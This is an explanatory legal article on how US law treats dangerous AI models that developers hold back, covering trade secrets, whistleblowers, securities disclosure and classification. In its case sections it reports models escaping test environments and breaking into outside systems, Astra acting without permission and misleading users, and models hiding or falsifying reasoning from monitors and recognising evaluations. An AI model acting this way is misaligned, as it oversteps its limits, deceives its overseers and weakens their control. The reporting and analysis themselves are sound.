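# The legal status of a dangerous AI model held back from release and kept secret

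## What it means to hold an unreleased model

An unreleased model is a trained AI model that its developer does not offer to the public. The developer may leave it in storage, use it inside the company or share it with a few chosen partners. Every AI company has such models, since products go through testing before launch and many experimental versions never become products. Developers usually hold them back for practical or commercial reasons. In a few cases, which became prominent in 2026, the developer or a government considers the model too dangerous to release. No single US statute governs these cases. The relevant rules come from trade secret law, export controls, secrecy statutes, emergency powers and the Constitution, and most of them are older than the technology.

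OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, held back a model as early as 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay itself did little good because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Huyen's objection applies to every later case, because holding a model back protects the public only until somebody else builds an equivalent one.

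### The parts of a model

A developer that holds a model holds several different things, and the law may treat each of them differently.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Ding and Anderson, reporting in November 2026, describe them as the internal settings that shape how a model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model, which is why hackers like open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Nobody can recall weights after publication. A copy works as well as the original, so a thief or a government could take the model and leave the developer's copy untouched. Seizure rules that developed around ships, mills and land fit this kind of taking awkwardly.

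The training code is the software that produced the weights. A competent team with enough money, data and computing power could use it to build a similar model. Know-how is what the staff have learned about which methods work and which fail. Officials cannot seize it, but contracts and export rules can limit whom the staff may tell.

Test reports record what the model can do, and they can be dangerous even without the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, faced this problem when one of its models found many unfixed software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company published only a cryptographic hash for many of them, a short fingerprint of the details that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Authorship may also matter, because officials have a better claim to control a report that government testers wrote than weights that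 private investors paid for.

The same model can be both released and withheld, depending on its safeguards, which are the filters and restrictions that a developer puts around the weights to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, that are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable broadly, with safeguards that limit it in risky areas, and reserves Mythos for vetted organisations. An order that names only "the model" therefore leaves it unclear whether it covers the released product, the withheld one, or both.

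### Forms of holding

When a model is in storage, its weights are on a disk and nobody runs them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model after it played a key role in a cyberattack in July 2026. The company has not publicly named the model. Deactivating a model ends its use but does not by itself erase the weights.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, for example to write code or do research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. Anthropic called it only "Model 2", and it was apparently more powerful than the company's best released model. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and longer tasks that it carried out on its own. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely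 trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release. A model may therefore be unreleased even if nobody has judged it too dangerous.

A model in internal use can still harm outsiders. In the July cyberattack, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Developers have begun to restrict internal use for this reason. In August, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its Astra model, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according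 to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even so, the company's standard for release is higher. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, citing CNBC, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that development has to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar".

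Partner access usually means that selected organisations send requests to the model and receive its answers without holding the weights. These requests often go through a cloud company. Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, announced that selected Google customers could use one of Anthropic's restricted models through Google's platform. An official who wanted to cut off such access might have to deal with both the developer and the cloud company.

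Sharing a model with government can mean briefing officials, giving government testers access, or handing over a copy of the weights. Officials can learn about the model from a briefing, but with a copy of the weights they can run it without the developer.

None of these forms requires complete secrecy. Anthropic published detailed test results for a model it refused to release, and it revealed Model 2 under a placeholder name. Outsiders cannot count the models that a company has never mentioned.

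### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of the risk of hacking. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many working exploits without human steering. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model reproduced a vulnerability and built a proof-of-concept exploit on its first attempt in 83.1% of cases. These figures are Anthropic's own. They have some outside support, since by Anthropic's account the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux have patched the flaws it described to them, one of which had survived for 27 years.

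At launch, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview for defensive work to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in more than 15 countries, on condition that each met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect civilian networks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of Mythos Preview, so it was not a finished product withdrawn at the last moment. He expected other developers to match it within six to 18 months. Ding and Anderson reported that it was still not generally available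 in November, although Anthropic had by then brought out successors in paired Fable and Mythos versions.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The problem was how the model behaved rather than one dangerous skill. In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misled users about what it had done. It was deceptive more often than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain said that OpenAI had made the model more persistent on difficult tasks, which also made it less likely to stay within its instructions.

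Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI planned to keep the base of the model and train it further for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Shelving a model can therefore mean skipping one version and releasing the next within two months. OpenAI cited its own safety standard, not a government order, as the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

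A week later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported much broader claims from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. In internal tests, they said, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep frontier models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

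An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that such models exist. The sources are anonymous, though, and outsiders cannot check how many models they meant or how dangerous those models are. Their account is consistent with what the companies have disclosed about Model 2 and the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarizes the Axios findings and notes researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry their own risks, which casts doubt on internal-only use as a remedy.

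### Three legal questions

Arguments about these cases tend to run three questions together:

- May the developer keep the model secret?
- May the state force the developer to restrict or hide it?
- May the state take it?

Whether a developer may withhold a model, whether a government may restrict it, and whether a government may take it are separate legal questions. A company that may lawfully keep a model secret may also be free to publish it, and the power to forbid a model's export does not give a government ownership of it. The GPT-6.1 Astra case involved only the developer's freedom to withhold. The state's power to restrict came up in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models. No government took the weights in any of the three cases above.

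The people with reason to complain also differ from case to case. If a developer conceals a danger, they are outsiders, such as the operators of systems the model could attack. If the state restricts the model, they are the developer and its customers. If the state takes the weights, they may include lenders and others with a financial interest in the weights.

US law has no category for "detaining" a dangerous AI model. Detention and the protections around it apply to persons (whether a model could have rights of its own is a separate matter). An official who wants to stop a model has to act on property, such as the servers and the company's interest in the weights; on information, such as the technical data and test results; or on people, meaning the company, its staff and its customers. An order "against Mythos" is in practice an order prohibiting Anthropic from doing certain things.

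Legal action can target a model's copies, its disclosure or its use, and each choice leaves gaps. Seizing a server in Virginia does not affect a copy in Oregon. A ban on disclosure can cover every copy, but the company may keep running the model internally. An order to stop running it generally binds only the company and those who act with it, so it does not affect a thief who already has the weights.

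### Where US executive power comes from

Orders of this kind would normally come from the executive branch, which needs legal authority for each one. The Constitution gives the President some powers directly, such as command of the armed forces. Congress grants many others by statute, often with conditions on who may act, what they must first find and what procedure they must follow. An executive order, which is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, can direct officials in using these powers, but it cannot create a new power over a private company. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it rejected President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

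An agency is a government body that carries out the law in a particular field. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items. Agencies have only the powers that Congress or a valid delegation gives them, so a lawyer faced with an order against a model held back from release would first look for the statute that authorizes the order.

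### A test case

Too little is known about the real cases to show where each legal power begins and ends, so an invented one helps. A US company has trained a model with private money. The weights are stored on rented servers in Virginia. Of the 300 staff with access, 60 are foreign nationals. The company and the government have each tested the model and found that it can build working attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories.

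The model's private funding weakens any claim that it is government information. The servers are rented from another company, which could receive its own order. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, so the company might need a licence to share the model with its foreign staff, even if nothing leaves Virginia. Because both sets of tests gave the same result, the parties dispute only who may decide what to do about the danger, not whether it exists. Four variants of this case change what the parties want.

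- Variant A: the company and the government both want secrecy. Neither has a reason to sue the other. What remains is whether anyone else, such as Congress, a state regulator or a water company, can find out that the model exists or demand reasons for the silence.
- Variant B: the company wants to release the model and the government objects. The policy dispute behind this variant is already public. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that limits on access to the best American models could undercut the administration's own strategy, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported.
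- Variant C: the company wants to go on using the model internally, and the government wants it stopped or handed over. Rules that apply only on release are no help to the government here. An order to stop would be a restriction, while a demand for the weights would be an attempt to take them, so the two need separate legal grounds.
- Variant D: an employee wants to disclose the danger. Employees were among those who spoke to Mills, without giving their names. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public deserves to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Much depends on what the employee discloses. A warning that the model can attack water works need not contain any technical detail, whereas the full test report might show a reader how to do it.

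## The developer's own right to keep a model secret

OpenAI did not need permission to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A US company owns what it builds with its own money and may decline to sell it. The Supreme Court recognised a trader's freedom to choose its customers in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it kept the antitrust exceptions to that freedom narrow. No general federal rule requires a company to announce that a product exists. A duty to disclose comes from a contract, securities law or a specific reporting statute such as California's. A developer that had promised a customer the model by October might owe that customer damages, but the public would have no claim.

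Shareholders can do little about a decision to withhold a model. Courts generally leave such choices to directors unless the directors act disloyally or fail to inform themselves. Anthropic's directors have more discretion than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of the people it affects alongside profit. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. An investor who wanted Mythos on general sale could not outvote the co-founders.

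A developer relies on trade secret law and on contracts with its staff and partners to stop other people from copying a withheld model or talking about it. The right to withhold the model does not itself prevent either.

### Weights, designs and findings as trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court anyone who acquires it by improper means, or who discloses or uses it in breach of a duty. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order officers to seize a stolen copy without warning the thief. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers business, scientific and technical information stored in any form. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot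 readily discover it.

Weights easily meet this test. The definition expressly includes programs, codes and compilations, and a rival with the weights would save the whole cost of training. A developer has to prove its precautions. In the test case, 300 people have access, which is acceptable if each needs it, has signed a confidentiality agreement and is recorded in the access logs. The precautions must also match the threats the company knows about. Anthropic warned investors that spies might take jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month as a precaution against theft of the weights.

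Federal criminal law on trade secrets once left out some software that companies used only internally. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out a programmer's conviction for taking trading code from Goldman Sachs, because the statute covered only secrets connected to products made for or placed in interstate commerce and the bank had no plan to sell the code. Congress rewrote the statute the same year to cover products and services used in commerce or intended for it, and the 2016 Act has similar wording. Anthropic's Model 2 should therefore qualify, since Axios reported that it brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Federal protection is less certain for a model that its owner keeps in storage and never intends to use. State trade secret statutes generally don't require a connection to commerce.

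A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is secret only to the extent that it differs from published research. Know-how is even harder to protect. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, trade secrets can include facts an employee has only memorised, but not personal skills. An engineer who moves to a competitor may use her judgement about training runs there, but not her former employer's exact recipe for one.

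The Act does not protect a developer against a rival that reaches the same result independently. Reverse engineering is also lawful, so a developer that gives partners access needs a contract that forbids them to train a copy on the model's answers. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 18 months, and trade secret law would not stop them from doing so independently.

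Whether a finding of danger is a trade secret depends on how much detail it includes. The full test report on the test-case model would contain the prompts that drew out the attacks, the working attacks and the scoring methods. Competitors and criminals would both pay for these, so they qualify. The bare conclusion that the model can attack industrial control systems is a more doubtful case. The company could argue that rivals would learn what is achievable and redirect their research. That argument has some force until someone announces a similar result, and very little after that. An employee could reply that the company mostly gains by avoiding alarm, regulation and lost sales, and that the statute protects information for its competitive value, not because it would embarrass the company. The reply seems stronger for a short warning without technical detail, though the Act does not settle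 the point.

She would also have some support in the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of case law that judges often consult but need not follow. According to its commentary, a person may sometimes be free to disclose another's secret when the information is relevant to public health or safety. The Act contains no such general exception. A confidentiality agreement can also cover information that is not a trade secret, so she might defeat the trade secret claim and still be liable for breach of contract.

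### What an employee may disclose

Variant D of the test case, in which an employee wants to disclose the danger, has a real precedent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report violations of law, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

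The same difficulty limits the immunity in section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code (2021). It protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The section, as published on GovInfo, also covers court documents filed under seal and requires employers to mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who was not given it.

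Suppose the employee in variant D takes the test report to a federal official because the model frightens her. The immunity applies if she suspects a violation, such as the company lying to a regulator or breaking an export rule, but not if she suspects none, however grave the danger. In either case, the section does not excuse her for getting the report by breaking into files she had no right to open.

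A separate rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, also applies. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It covers private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. So if the test-case company had told its investors that the model was harmless, the employee could report the lie to the SEC whatever she had signed. The rule does not cover a warning about water systems that has no connection to investors.

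California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to fitting her situation because it can protect her even if the company has not broken the law. A developer of the largest models may not use a contract or policy to silence a covered employee, or retaliate against her, when she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule matters because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, almost nobody can prove that a firing was retaliation.

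Two definitions narrow this protection. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Of the 300 people with access to the test-case weights, perhaps a few dozen would qualify, and an engineer who saw the test report by chance would not. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed type. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that could plan and run an attack alone would meet that test, but one that writes attacks for human hackers to launch might not. An employee would also have more certain protection working in California than in Virginia, because courts presume that California's labour laws don't apply outside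 the state.

None of these rules protects a disclosure to a journalist, which may explain why Mills's sources stayed anonymous. A warning without technical detail would lower the risk of a trade secret claim, but the company could still dismiss the employee and sue her for breach of contract. If the government had classified the findings, she could also face criminal prosecution.

A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill part of the gap. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety. The last category would help the employee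 in variant D even if nobody had broken a law. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November. It will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the session ends in early January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

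### What investors must learn about a withheld model

When a company sells shares, it takes on duties towards the people who buy them. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It had sent its first confidential draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The statement, made on Form S-1, contains the prospectus for investors.

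The form has no item on unreleased models, but the company must describe the material risks of the investment and the known trends and uncertainties that could affect its results. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Holding back a flagship model may well be material, especially at a company that depends on frequent launches, though a failed experiment usually is not. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. Investors need to know the business consequences of holding back a model, but they have no claim to the weights or to the details of an attack.

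In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a company's silence alone (a "pure omission") under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The rules for a public offering are stricter. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if its registration statement omits a required material fact, and buyers need not prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

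A company may also mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has come about. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held this in 2023 in a case against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Anthropic warns in its filing that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A developer that had already found a serious danger in a model it was running in-house could not safely rely on that warning alone.

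Anthropic reduced that risk by describing events that had already happened. According to Hindustan Times, the filing reports that four of Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during safety tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read an individual's personal data. In a passage of the draft quoted by Wang and Soni, Anthropic also warns that models may recognise a safety evaluation, which limits its ability to judge them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

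*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, argued that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A soft tone is not by itself a misstatement, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it omits facts about its basis. A sentence such as "we believe our models are safe" would be open to challenge if the company's own testers had just reported the opposite.

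Exaggerating the danger carries a risk as well. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to list, but one that could benefit it. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies to investors that it is powerful, so a company that did this to sell shares would need test results to support the claim. Secrecy also creates a risk of insider trading. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and anyone who sold while knowing that the company had secretly shelved an important model could be guilty of this offence.

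### When a safety policy binds its author

Most large developers publish a policy on when they will hold a model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, covers outside review and how the company publishes and redacts its risk reports. Such a policy is not ordinarily a contract with the public, and the developer can rewrite it. In the first version, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that promise missing from the policy in force in May 2025, when the company released a model under third-level protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

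A policy can expose a developer to legal action when people rely on it and it turns out to be untrue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2020 it accused Zoom of claiming stronger encryption for video calls than it provided, and Zoom settled. An AI developer would face a similar claim if it advertised that it tested every model for hacking skills before launch but had skipped the tests. A promise about future conduct is harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to show that the promise misled customers when they relied on it, and a company that openly announces a change has a good defence. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC's statute, though state consumer laws may let them.

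Investors have found such documents hard to use in court. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, the Ninth Circuit treated a corporate code of ethics as a statement of aspirations and rejected a fraud claim based on it. SB 53 goes further than either body of law, because it prohibits the largest developers from making materially false statements about whether they comply with their own published safety frameworks.

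These rules reward a developer for promising less. Anthropic presented its 2026 rewrite of the policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. That preference is reasonable, but no regulator can enforce a commitment that the company has deleted.

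### Secrets in government hands

A developer that briefs officials or gives them test results keeps its trade secrets if it shares them in confidence. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, federal employees who disclose such material without legal authority face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The developer cannot sue under the Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing the material unlawfully.

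The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets outsiders request government records. Its Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court did not decide whether that promise is required, so a developer is safer getting one in writing. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally tell the company about a request and let it object before they release anything.

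In variant A, where the developer and the government both want secrecy, a water company that had heard rumours of the model could file such a request. The agency could probably withhold the developer's own test report under Exemption 4. The exemption would cover only the parts of the government testers' report that repeat the developer's confidential information, because the agency wrote that report rather than obtaining it. To withhold the rest, the agency would need another exemption, such as the one for classified records. The water company could sue and make the agency justify each refusal, but it could not use FOIA to obtain documents that only the developer holds.

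FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, and congressional committees can subpoena a company directly, even for trade secrets. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicting after the November elections that his party would need "new forests" to print all its subpoenas.

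## When the government can classify a privately built model

An official can usually classify the government's own report on a dangerous model, but not a model that a company built with its own money, even if both reveal the same danger. The difference is who owns or controls the information.

Classification is a formal government decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security, and it limits who may see that information. Apart from nuclear Restricted Data, which a statute keeps secret, most of the rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, described the order as the source of the rules. The office's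 list of official notices showed no replacement by early November.

Section 1.1 of the order allows classification only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. An original classification authority makes the decision. This is an official with written authority to classify information in the first instance.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it on the government's behalf, or controls it.
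3. The information falls into one of eight categories. They include weapons systems, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

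An authorised official could easily place the test-case model's hacking ability in a listed category and describe the damage. The second condition is the obstacle because the company owns the weights and decides who may use them.

### Why private ownership usually prevents classification

The order repeats the ownership-or-control condition in its definition of "information", so officials cannot avoid the condition by stressing how dangerous the model is. A private researcher who finds a flaw in a dam's control software has not created a classified secret, however serious the flaw. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* calls ordinary information "born in the open", meaning it becomes secret only when the government acts.

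Even companies that already do classified work can keep some information outside the classification system. The rules for them are in *§ 117.13 Classification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An official can classify information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract only if it meets the ownership-or-control condition and incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. A model that the company trained on public text and its own data would fail both tests.

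The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the items do not reveal separately. A model trained on public data might fit that description, but it must still meet the ownership-or-control condition.

### Contracts, tuning and classified networks

A government contract is the most direct way to meet the condition. If the Pentagon commissions a model to attack control systems, the company produces the weights for the government, and an official could classify them even if the company kept the copyright. By contrast, a company that sells an agency an ordinary subscription to a general product made that product for all its customers, and probably before the agency subscribed.

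However, contracts may give the government considerable power over a commercial model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system on which US forces depend. A contract clause to that effect is better read as giving the agency a veto over changes to the delivered system, without authority over who else may see the underlying model. An agency might still argue that the clause gives it control of the weights.

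Government funding is weaker evidence than a government order that a company produced a model for the government. An agency that paid for the whole training run could plausibly make that claim. But under standard federal contract terms, a contractor usually keeps ownership of its software, and the government receives broader rights to use it as the public share of the cost rises. A research grant or free computing time may support work the company does for its own purposes. The description of what the company must deliver therefore matters more than the amount of public money.

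A version that the company tunes for an agency is easier to classify because it was made for the government. If the tuning uses classified data, the result may also fall under the rules on derivative classification, which apply when someone restates classified information or generates it in a new form. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so it would be risky for the company to argue that weights are only numbers and do not disclose that data. The original weights contain no classified data and remain unclassified as long as the company does not merge the agency's tuning back into them.

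Installing the weights on a classified network gives an agency a further argument for classifying the model. The agency controls who can use that copy, and security staff may refuse to let it leave the network. But agencies also run commercial word processors on classified networks, and nobody treats every copy of those programs as secret. The agency can classify its prompts, the answers that reveal its work, and its system setup, while the company's copy in Virginia keeps its old status. In March, ISOO (2026) barred agency staff from entering classified information into internet-connected AI systems, but that guidance does not set a test for when a model itself becomes classified.

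### Whether regulation amounts to control

The government's broadest claim would be that its power to regulate a model amounts to control. If BIS requires a licence before the company may share the model's weights with foreigners, the government has a say in who receives them. A CIA rule on requests for records, eCFR's *§ 1908.02 Definitions*, lends the claim some support because it defines control as ownership or the CIA's authority, under a statute or privilege, to regulate access to records.

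The general regulation that implements the order uses a narrower definition. eCFR's *Subpart I—Reporting and Definitions* defines control as the authority of the agency that originates information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. The 1995 order that preceded the present one used the same words. No agency originated the test-case weights, so the claim probably fails. If the claim were accepted, the condition would be almost meaningless, because the government regulates access to many private technologies that nobody regards as classified. Congress would also have had little reason to pass separate secrecy laws for private nuclear research and patent applications.

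Testing a model does not give the government control of it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes federal access to frontier models subject to nondisclosure and intellectual property protections, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. These protections imply that the developer still owns the model.

### Classified tests of unclassified models

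When government testers write a report, the government has produced the information, so the ownership-or-control condition is met. The government can classify the testers' methods, their results and any attack code obtained from the model, if disclosure would cause the necessary damage. It can classify a threshold it sets on the same grounds. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to decide which models count as covered frontier models. A model can exceed that threshold without becoming classified.

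In the test case, the company already knows the classified report's main finding from its own tests. The government can classify its own account of that finding, but doing so does not classify the company's independent tests. An agency could likewise classify a memo that summarises the company's report without changing the status of the original.

If the company accepts a classified briefing, and an engineer reads the government's report and then writes her own for the company, officials may suspect that she copied from it. The company would be wise to keep dated records of its own findings or, before the briefing, to publish cryptographic hashes of them, as Anthropic did with software flaws.

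### How secrecy duties reach a company and its staff

A company normally takes on classification duties by agreement. To do classified work on its own premises, it needs a facility clearance, which requires a sponsor that needs the work done. The government examines the company's foreign ownership and clears its senior managers, and the company signs a security agreement. It must then follow the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which covers classified information that contractors receive or develop. A developer can refuse these duties, but it then loses the contract or the classified briefing.

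An employee may see classified information only if she has been found eligible for access, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. The usual agreement, Standard Form 312, binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. If she breaks it, she may lose her clearance and her job, and the government can sue her. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without the review his secrecy agreement required.

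Non-citizens can rarely get even limited access to classified information, so the test-case company could not show the government's report to most or all of its 60 foreign staff. The other 240 would each need clearance and a reason to read it. The classification order would not stop any of the 300 from continuing to work on the company's unclassified weights.

An employee without a clearance has made no promise to the government, and the order's penalties apply to officials, contractors and similar parties. Her employer's confidentiality agreement still binds her, and so does the criminal law, which applies whether or not she has signed anything.

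### What the Espionage Act adds

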